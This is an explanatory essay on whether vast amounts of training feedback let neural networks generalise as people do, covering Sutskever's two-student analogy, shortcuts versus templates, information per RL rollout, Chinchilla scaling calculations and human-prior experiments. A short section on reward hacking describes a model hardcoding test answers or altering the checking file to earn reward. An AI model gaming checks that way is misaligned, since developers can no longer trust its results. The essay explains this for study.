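# Whether far more training feedback can make deep learning systems generalise as people do

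## The question and the ideas it depends on

In deep learning, engineers train software to do a task, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence, instead of writing out the steps. The software is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units. In each round of training, called a feedback cycle, the network produces an output, receives a correction or a reward, and changes slightly as a result. Present-day systems go through vastly more feedback cycles than any person could in a lifetime. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces an ability that carries over to new problems, as human understanding often does, or an enormous stock of tricks that fail on problems outside the training.

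In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained the pessimistic reading by comparing two students. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had remarked, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI models seem smarter than their economic effect would imply. Sutskever asked him to imagine one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that today's models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers gather every competition problem in existence and then generate variations for extra practice. His overall view was that "these models somehow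 just generalize dramatically worse than people".

Generalising here means performing well on cases that were not in training. Sutskever gives an everyday example of a model failing to do this. A programmer asks the model to fix a bug, and it apologises and introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

The two students are a thought experiment. One reaches a high standard after only 100 hours of practice, so that student is unusually talented by assumption (Sutskever calls this talent the "it" factor, and says he knew such a student as an undergraduate). The comparison illustrates that the same contest result is weaker evidence of general ability when it follows more practice on contest problems. It does not imply that the other student's extra 9,900 hours did any harm.

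### How feedback changes a network

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad an output was. For every weight, a calculation called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

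new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

A toy network with two weights shows this. It "adds" two numbers by multiplying the first by *u* and the second by *v*, then summing the results. Both weights start at 0.5, so for 2 + 3 it outputs 2.5 instead of 5. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, one feedback cycle moves *u* to 0.55 and *v* to 0.575, and the output rises to about 2.83. After many repetitions of the same sum, the output settles at 5, with *u* near 0.88 and *v* near 1.08. The network now gets its only exercise right, but for 7 + 1 it outputs about 7.27. More training on 2 + 3 will not help, because the error there is already zero. If 7 + 1 is added to the exercises, the only weights that get both sums right are 1 and 1, which add any two numbers correctly.

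So the variety of the feedback can matter more than its amount. However, the toy case is unrealistically easy because it has only two weights and a built-in form that suits addition, so two exercises are enough to determine the weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and a great many settings of them can fit the same training material but behave differently on other inputs.

Language models usually get their feedback in several stages, starting with pretraining. The model reads a huge body of text and, at each point, predicts the next token, usually a word or part of one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Every token therefore provides feedback without anyone having to label the text by hand. Sutskever sees two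 strengths in pretraining: there is so much text, and developers need not think hard about which text to include. He also finds the results very difficult to reason about, because a given mistake may occur only because the text happened to offer little support on that point.

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same calculation on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset, typically requests paired with good answers that people have written or selected. Training raises the probability of these demonstrated answers, which teaches the model the form of a helpful reply or the conventions of a specialist task. A demonstration does not show whether a different answer the model might have produced itself would also have worked.

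Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fills that gap by training the model on its own attempts at tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. If two rollouts out of eight succeed, training makes the steps in those two more probable and the steps in the other six less probable. In the plain version that Sutskever describes, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it submits a solution, and a single score at the end is the training signal for all of them. He wants more use of value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going, as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He thinks they would make reinforcement learning more efficient but would not make anything possible that was impossible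 before.

RLVR also requires developers to choose what a model practises, which pretraining had mostly spared them. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. The training distribution is the mixture of cases that training draws on, with their frequencies, and cases outside it are called out-of-distribution. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends. A model can still adapt to material in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change the weights.

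### From stored answers to a rule

Arguments about whether models "really understand" go wrong early because people mean different things by phrases such as "just pattern matching" or "a look-up table", as *Against LLM reductionism* argues. Using one task as an example helps to define a few terms. Suppose a model is trained to add two whole numbers, and its training data contains sums of numbers with up to two digits and fewer sums of three-digit numbers.

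Memorisation is storing answers to particular cases without learning a procedure that would produce answers to others. A learner could store 36 + 59 = 95 along with the sum of every other pair of numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 ordered pairs in that range and a million from 0 to 999, and each further digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100. If a sum isn't stored, the learner can only guess or give no answer.

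A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when conditions change. To add 36 and 59, a model might combine two rough patterns to get 95: a number in the high thirties plus one in the high fifties comes to somewhere in the nineties, and a 6 plus a 9 gives a final 5. This works whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true total, because only one number in that range has the right last digit. For 4,836 + 2,759, an estimate accurate to within one per cent leaves fifteen candidates that end in 5. The model has done much more than memorise, since it can solve two-digit sums it never saw, but it still does not add. In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Rohit Krishnan describes the same problem in self-driving cars. He says engineers fix one odd case after another because the patterns the models learnt did not represent the world well enough.

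A template is a higher-level shortcut, a stored solution pattern with slots to fill. Here it could be a worked layout for adding two three-digit numbers, with six blanks for the digits and fixed places for the carries. It gives the exact answer for every sum that fits, but it has no room for a four-digit number and doesn't show how to do the sum in base eight.

The rule for addition is the carrying procedure. Working from right to left, one adds the two digits in each column and any carry, writes down the remainder after dividing by ten, and carries the quotient to the next column. For 36 + 59, 6 + 9 makes 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1; then 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9, giving 95. The same steps work for numbers of any length, and replacing ten with eight adapts them to base eight.

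All of these learners could score full marks on a test of two-digit sums, and their answers would differ only on new cases. The boundaries between them are not sharp. The three-digit layout, for example, becomes the carrying procedure if its middle column can repeat. Real systems may also combine stored answers for common sums with a partial procedure for the rest. People don't generalise fully in everything either. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) gives the example of tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions, which is easy to define but which hardly anyone could play in their head without long training or tools.

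### The template account

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, holds that language models have moved up this scale only as far as templates. Kaj Sotala (2025) quotes his account at length in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. In his account, models work from the top down. They retrieve the stored problem that most closely matches the new one, fill in some details, and solve that version. People work from the bottom up. They may also start from a stored pattern, but they then build a fresh model of the problem in front of them and keep correcting it until it fits. Ruthenis compares the bottom-up method to colouring in an irregular shape with a pencil, and the top-down method to covering the shape with a collage from a box of paper cut-outs. If the box is big enough, the collage can match the shape as closely as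 anyone likes.

Sotala gives an example of a misapplied template from his own experience. He was planning a story with Claude, Anthropic's model, about two federal agents who investigate a haunted hospital. Claude suggested that the agents pose as health and safety inspectors to get into restricted areas. Characters in undercover stories often do this, but these agents had police powers and could have shown their badges.

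Another case fits the account less well. Sotala gave several models of early 2025 a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board and asked for the smallest number of moves. They made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum when 15 were enough. But when he first asked Claude how to find the shortest solution in general, it named a suitable algorithm, and when he then gave it the same puzzle, it wrote and ran code that found the 15 moves. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote such a search program without any hint. These models could therefore carry out the general procedure, but they did not always use it when it was needed. That is still a serious fault, but it is not quite how a model would behave if it had stored only templates and no principles.

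Ruthenis concedes that a large enough collection would match human reliability in the limit, but he thinks it would be ruinously expensive. He also suggested that the approach might reach its limit at around the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. That guess now looks wrong. In March 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's astonishment that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem on which Knuth had spent several weeks. Ruthenis's account could still hold without that limit, since a larger collection covers more cases, but it becomes harder to test if every success is attributed to a larger collection.

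### Shortcuts and cheating

People often confuse shortcuts with reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing a program that adds, and checks the program on twenty sums. The model could write a program that only lists those twenty answers, or it could alter the file that does the checking, even though it may be able to add numbers that require carrying. This happens because the checker doesn't fully measure what the developer wanted, and a better checker would fix it. With a shortcut, the checker can mark every answer correctly, and the model still gets sums wrong that the checker never set.

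In the interview, Sutskever suspected that teams take inspiration from well-known tests when they decide what a model should practise. Patel joked in response that the real reward hackers are the human researchers. Even if a model trained that way earns its score by solving the problems, the score will overstate how well it does elsewhere.

### Three claims that need separate answers

Sutskever's example of the two students suggests three conclusions, each of which could be true without the next: machines need more feedback than people, they still generalise worse after getting it, and more feedback cannot fix this.

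The claim that machines need more feedback than people has the widest support. Frank (2023) agrees that this is true of language models, since people pick up new tasks from far less data than even the smallest models need. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, puts the gap for learning to drive at a thousandfold or more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes how such comparisons are made, because a new driver has already had roughly two decades of pretraining and is only fine-tuning. The disagreement is about sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and a learner that needs more of either could still learn the underlying rule.

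Sutskever, Sotala and Ruthenis all say that the finished systems generalise worse than people. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken have denied that the systems' failures show this. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports their argument that the models can reason but make errors too often. If each step of a task has a 5 per cent chance of error, a task of 15 steps succeeds only 46 per cent of the time (0.95^15). If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the success rate rises to 86 per cent without any new kind of ability. This explains failures on long tasks well but failures on short ones poorly. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a post from October 2025, notes that every new model still failed some trick riddles that take a person about a minute.

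The strongest claim is that more feedback of the present kind cannot fix deep learning's weakness at generalising. François Chollet, who devised the ARC visual puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, made this claim in 2024, and Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, expected none of the known routes of progress to reach human-level general intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagrees. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a summary of his February 2026 interview with Patel, he accepts that models need far more data than people. But he sees reinforcement learning improving along the same kind of curve as pretraining did, with a similar gain each time training is multiplied by a given factor. His examples are mathematics contests and code, where developers also concentrate training, so a growing stock of templates might produce much the same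 curve without better generalisation.

Several doubters hold a weaker view than Chollet did. Sutskever thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, and he takes human learning as proof that some better method exists. Sotala was initially about 70 per cent confident that reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering, would not change the overall picture. He lowered that to 30 per cent at most after discussion with his readers.

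## How much feedback machines and people receive, and what explains the difference

Machines need more feedback than people by almost any measure, but the size of the gap varies enormously with what one counts and how much of a person's earlier experience one includes.

### Words, games and miles

Dwarkesh Patel's essay on sample efficiency, also published as *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 210 million words, close to Patel's figure of 200 million. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have disclosed much larger training sets: about 15 trillion tokens each for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. That is roughly 70,000 to 200,000 times as much. Patel puts the ratio for the leading closed models at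 close to a million, but their developers do not publish token counts, so he guessed up to hundreds of trillions. A word usually takes slightly more than one token, so converting tokens to words would reduce all of these ratios by perhaps a quarter.

Games show a similar difference. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. It then played against versions of itself. DeepMind did not publish the total amount of self-play, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the LessWrong post that disputes such comparisons, estimates it at 13,300 years from the published training speed. Twelve groups of learners each processed about 25,000 new steps a second for 44 days, and each step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time. A person can become competitive at the game in well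 under a year.

How much more driving experience machines receive than people depends on whether one counts a person's life before learning to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have covered about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion with the company's driver-assistance software in control. At 30 miles an hour, those distances take 6.7 million and 333 million hours. Waymo's total is more than 300,000 times the teenager's practice. Patel also counts the teenager's 16 years of general physical experience, and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude. That is right for Tesla's total, which is about 3,600 times the waking hours in 16 years. Waymo's real driving time is only about 70 times those hours, although Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

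RLVR adds another kind of repetition. Patel says a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts, or rollouts, at each task, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. The usual training method needs several rollouts of the same task because it compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. Patel also describes hundreds of experts per skill writing example answers and marking schemes, even for skills as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files.

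These totals measure exposure to words or tokens, which is not quite the same as the number of feedback cycles. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They updated its weights once per batch of 1.5 million tokens, and doubled the batch size to 3 million midway through. The model therefore received 1.4 trillion corrections, but its weights changed only about 700,000 times, each time by the average correction over a batch. Nobody knows how often hearing a word changes a person's brain. Exposure alone therefore doesn't show how much a learner could have learned.

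### How much one cycle can teach

Information theory measures that in bits. Learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives −log2(*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit and an event with one chance in four gives 2. In pretraining, the correction identifies the actual next token, and the less the model expected that token, the more bits it gets. A pass-or-fail reward only reports which of two things happened. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the reward carries on average

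H(*p*) = −*p* log2(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*)

The average information from a success-or-failure result is highest, at 1 bit per rollout, when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, each success carries 6.6 bits and each failure about 0.014 bits, for an average of 0.08 bits per rollout. A hundred such rollouts give about 8 bits, half of what a single token can give a model at the start of pretraining.

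In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can gain per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the next token carries at most about 16 bits. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model soon predicts much of the text correctly. Reasoning models of early 2025 wrote 10,000 tokens or more in a rollout before they received a reward, so they gained at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that a rollout would need about a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than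 pretraining.

Ord gives several reasons not to take this factor at face value. It compares upper limits, and a model may fall well short of either. Rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) is a longer reply that builds on that last point. It tries to explain why reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten, despite delivering so little information. It proposes that the reward's one bit is entirely about success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting tokens has no bearing on success. In support, it cites evidence that training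 a model to predict every token in its own successful rollouts works less well than training on the rewards, even though it provides far more bits from the same material. The argument is openly speculative and includes no new experiments, but it accounts for both the speed and the narrowness of the gains. A few relevant bits can move a model only a short distance, so pretraining must already have brought it close to success, and this kind of training could not teach it English from scratch.

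Ord's best guess is similar. He expects reinforcement learning to produce deep ability in the areas where developers apply it and little elsewhere. If this is right, we can infer very little about how broadly a model has learned from its thousand rollouts per task. Comparing those rollouts with a student's attempts also overstates the student's efficiency, because a student who gets a problem wrong can usually find out which line of the working was wrong, and that correction carries much more than one bit.

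### Evolution and the genome

A common reply to such comparisons is that evolution served as our pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is too small, at 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, at about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each can hold only two bits. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. That leaves one bit of genome for every 25,000 synapses, which is too little to store a set of learned connection strengths.

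It could still have done a lot with less. The two-weight network learned to add from only two exercises because its form already suited addition, and such a form takes very few bits to specify. Patel accepts something like this. He thinks evolution found good hyperparameters (settings, such as the step size, that govern training) and good loss functions, and that the brain then does the equivalent of training its weights within a lifetime. Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, argued that the loss functions mattered more.

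There is some evidence from machines that built-in drives help. DeepMind's Agent57 received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set of Atari games. One of them was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that a player who explores at random hardly ever scores. This is evidence that curiosity improves exploration, though Agent57 needed far more practice than a person does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from theories of the brain, has written a lot about innate rewards but does not think they explain much of the gap.

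Patel has another argument, which would hold even if evolution accounted for all of pretraining. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, while a model that has finished pretraining needs hundreds of experts to prepare its practice material. The LessWrong post replies that pretrained models often learn new things quickly too, and can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in the prompt or use a programming library after reading its documentation once.

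The two sides are describing different kinds of learning. One means in-context learning, which is lost when the conversation ends unless someone supplies the material again, while Patel means lasting professional skill. But he gives no measurement of how much data a pretrained model needs to learn, say, a new programming language to the standard of a programmer who already knows several. That comparison would be the fairest, since both learners would start with prior training, yet the essays offer the fewest numbers for it.

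### What the senses add

A count of words leaves out the sights, sounds and physical contact that a child also receives. The LessWrong post estimates how much information comes through vision. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits a second. With an allowance for the overlap between the two eyes, the total is 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds that a child spends awake before the age of 12. The machine's 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, hold 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this estimate, the child receives 15 times as much information as the machine.

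Patel converts the same experience into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the child receives far less data than the machine. The two estimates differ so much because most of what the eye sends barely changes from one moment to the next, and there is no agreed way to convert it into an equivalent amount of text.

Evidence from blind people does not depend on the conversion. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data that reaches the brain. Yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight, and he says the same of deafblind people. If people can have general ability without 99 per cent of the data, the volume of data cannot be what produces that ability.

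This does not make the senses dispensable, since deafblind people still handle objects, move around and feel the results of what they do, and nobody has ever grown up on text alone. Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count, and fluent signers take in a great deal of language from other signers, so his claim adds little to the argument from blindness.

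### How much data a bigger model would save

Another explanation is size. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters (weights) in a leading model, a ratio of 20. The LessWrong post compares 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a ratio of 15. Both comparisons count one synapse as one parameter, which is a guess.

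What such a ratio could buy follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that depend on the text and the type of network.

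The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger must therefore train it on about 1 per cent less data. This reduces the size term by α per cent and increases the data term by β per cent. At the best split, the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now suppose that the number of parameters becomes unlimited. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to that whole sum without making the loss any worse. The amount of data can fall from D to D′, where

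B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), the saving is a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed about 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. Their exponents (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) give a factor of 7.1.

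The Chinchilla model, for example, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, its limited size adds 0.08 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.075, on top of an E of 1.82. An infinitely large model could reach the same total loss with about 190 billion tokens.

Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is about 2.8 bits per token, close to Ord's figure of 3, but E accounts for 2.6 of those bits. By this fit, most of the information in a late pretraining correction is detail that no model could have predicted.

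Patel's "factor of ~10" for unlimited parameters is therefore about right. For a model the size of the brain, the same formula gives a saving of only about a factor of four. The saving changes a lot, however, if the starting point is not compute-optimal, meaning that the developer did not split the compute budget in the best way.

| Starting model | New number of parameters | Saving in data, original constants | Saving in data, refitted constants |
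|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 times as many | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Compute-optimal | Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| A tenth of the optimal size, with ten times the data | Unlimited | About 200 times | About 160 times |

The last row matters because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more data than is optimal under the formula. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, against about 20 for a compute-optimal model. Patel's calculation leaves such models out. By the refitted formula, an infinitely large model trained on about 90 billion tokens could match a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. That is still about 450 times a person's 200 million words, but the smaller model's data is 75,000 times as much.

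Model size may explain even more of the gap in driving. The software that steers a Tesla has to run on a computer in the car, and the one described in the LessWrong post has 16 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has more than a thousand times as many synapses. A developer who cannot enlarge the model has to train it on more miles of driving instead.

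### How far the formula can be trusted

The calculation relies on the formula where it performs worst. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five models with the least data for their size out of their fit, because the losses were up to 70 per cent higher than in runs with similar budgets. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a similar problem in a much larger set of runs, where the formula worked well when model size and data were balanced but poorly when one was very large relative to the other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice about how to split a budget between size and data, but that advice concerns models in which the two are balanced.

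Videau and colleagues trace the errors to the plus sign between the size and data terms, which implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. Their own version raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. This leaves the condition for the best split unchanged, so the same expression for the saving still applies, and their fitted exponents put it between 2.6 and 8.6. Patel said that different constants would not change the nature of his result, and here it survives a change in the formula as well. (Their fits also give a lower E, so the division of the loss into learnable and unlearnable parts remains uncertain.)

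Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person receives by adulthood, with no limit on computing. With the standard training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it fitted the peculiarities of the training text too closely. When they increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, to about 30 times the usual level, performance again improved steadily with model size. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best one, even with unlimited computing.

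So the formula describes one way of training and does not limit what anyone could learn from the data. But the improvement is modest compared with the gap between these models and a person, who can hold a conversation after encountering the same number of words. Kim and colleagues project that the loss of their averaged 300-million-parameter models would level off at 3.27, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 4 per cent.

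Another problem with the comparison is that all these calculations hold the loss fixed, but people never reach a language model's loss. Even the models of 2022 predicted the next token better than people do. The model has absorbed far more languages and subjects than anyone could, while the person can do things with a small vocabulary that a model trained on the same amount of text could not. A ratio of 75,000 or 200,000 compares only the amount of input, and it does not mean that a person learns 200,000 times as much from each word.

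### Learning from imagined experience

RLVR adjusts a model's behaviour using rewards for attempts it has actually made. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. It can then practise or plan using those predictions, and so learn more from each hour of real experience. Byrnes and the LessWrong post both describe something of this kind as missing from today's language models.

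Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues built in 2025, learned Minecraft this way. From 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, it first learned to predict what the screen would show after a given action. It then improved its play by trial and error inside its own predictions, without practising in the real game. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of decisions, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to learn to do it from recordings alone. It also did much better than earlier systems that had imitated 100 times as much play. Even when given the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, it learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of an action.

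EfficientZero V2 (2024) beats the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after 100,000 steps, or about two hours, of real play on each. Before it acts, it searches through imagined sequences of moves, and it later goes back over old experience with its improved model. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its median is 1.29 and its mean is 2.43. Its results vary widely between games. In *Crazy Climber* it scores 112,000 against the human 36,000, but in *Private Eye* it scores 100 against about 70,000.

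Agents that learn a world model from two hours of play beat people mostly in fast games that reward the player often. Their heavy defeats come in games with rare rewards, where the player has to explore or carry out a long plan. People start those games with knowledge the agents lack, such as that keys open doors, and people become much slower when experimenters disguise such familiar cues.

When Dreamer 4 practises inside its predictions, no real game takes place, but it still acts, receives a reward and changes its weights, so each round is a feedback cycle. Byrnes made this point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, he would still regard the 40 million games as important to understanding how it learns.

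People may do something similar without noticing, since the brain does replay recent experience. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that unconscious simulation might run orders of magnitude faster than real life, which would give people many more feedback cycles than anyone has counted. Byrnes finds this implausible, and notes that someone playing chess in their head has mostly stopped paying attention to their surroundings, so imagined practice takes time away from new experience.

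Self-driving cars suggest that a world model is not enough either. Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned simulators, but they still use vastly more driving than a teenager learning to drive.

### What the gap implies

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, and that no amount of growth in current models will put machines on it. He thinks the models can still be useful, because a company can train a model once, at great expense, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. It can therefore afford to keep adding common tasks to the training distribution. Jobs that keep producing unforeseen problems are harder to cover this way, and he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

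Byrnes also thinks that current methods lack something fundamental, but he expects the missing algorithm to need little computing power to run. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, and that a gaming graphics card would probably be enough for human-level intelligence at human speed. He has since extended this guess to training. If his estimate of learned information is right, the brain is not a gigantic model in any useful sense, and its size explains much less than its synapse count would suggest. He bases his hardware estimate mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, rather than on sample efficiency.

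The LessWrong post argues that no major ingredient is missing. It attributes most of the gap between machines and people to unfair comparisons. It expects larger models, world models, better use of existing data and methods for continued learning to close most of the rest, though these usually require more computing. It also notes that developers have had little reason to use text efficiently while they could always collect more.

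For text, the figures above suggest that unlimited model size reduces the data needed by a factor of at most 8.5 from a compute-optimal start, and the recipe of Kim and colleagues reduces it by a factor of about 5. If the two multiply, which is optimistic, a gap of 75,000 to 200,000 shrinks to somewhere between 1,700 and 4,500. It might shrink to about 90 if the starting point is a small model trained on a great excess of data. Inherited structure, the senses, or differences between what people and models learn would have to explain the remainder, and nobody has put a convincing number on any of these. The post may still be right that the gap disappears, but the factors that can be calculated are not enough to close it.

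Byrnes has proposed a fairer comparison for driving, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years in varied virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He says no known algorithm would then drive like a person. He argues that if one could, someone would have done this by now, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing. The LessWrong post's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied real driving. The enlarged model would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a Tesla.

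## How people generalise, and where they fail to

People bring years of relevant experience to almost every new task, so a quick success is weak evidence of how well they learn from the task itself. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) estimated how much that experience helps by making much of it useless. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They then redrew the game with unfamiliar graphics but kept the layout and the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version.

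With ordinary graphics, people finished in 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, they took 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 reached the key before the door, which nearly everyone had done in the original. Decoy blocks, which hid where the objects were, raised the average to 7.7 minutes. In the version that hid all these cues, players took about 20 minutes and died 40 times. These figures probably understate the difficulty, because the game stopped after 30 minutes and many players gave up. Many said they could solve this version only by memorising it.

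The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game of the same kind. It needed about 4 million actions whether or not the objects looked familiar, while people needed about 3,000 with familiar graphics and 6,500 without. Familiar graphics accounted for a factor of about two in the 1,300-fold gap. Hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold in the full game. If it did the same in the smaller one, the program would still need more than 100 times as many actions as people. But those players would still know that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals, so the remaining gap could reflect this knowledge rather than a better way of learning.

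Such knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and never found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning the same objects from the same pictures

A fairer comparison gives the machine some earlier training too. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) taught people and six image-recognition networks to sort objects into three families. A program that imitates growth and evolution generated the objects, so neither people nor networks could have seen them before. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, as a rough substitute for a person's visual experience.

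Training took six rounds. In each round, the learners classified the same 36 pictures and received the correct answers, and then classified 51 new pictures without feedback.

| Learners | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% | 0.2 points |
| Three older networks | 92% | 75% | 11 to 23 points |
| Three newer networks | 96% | 83% | 5 to 26 points |

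The accuracies are from the last round for people and the best round for networks. The lag is the average gap between accuracy on training pictures and on new ones, over the rounds in which a learner was making progress. Data efficiency is the gain in accuracy on new pictures per training picture, and it was about equal for people and networks. Both people and networks were clearly above chance by the second round.

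Huber and colleagues conclude that people form general categories at once, while networks first learn details of the training pictures. But the difference may instead reflect how well each memorised those pictures. The newer networks did better than people on new pictures, and they show a lag because they did even better on the training pictures. People saw each picture for only 0.3 seconds, so they may have been unable to memorise all 36. The human results also come from only seven people. The researchers tested 12, but excluded one who scored too well at the start and four who did not clearly improve.

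The evidence for equal efficiency is stronger because other work also supports it. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), people and 86 pretrained networks all learned within a few trials which features of natural images mattered. So the enormous gaps in total training do not mean that a pretrained network needs more examples than a person for every new task. However, sorting pictures is very different from the professional skills Patel has in mind.

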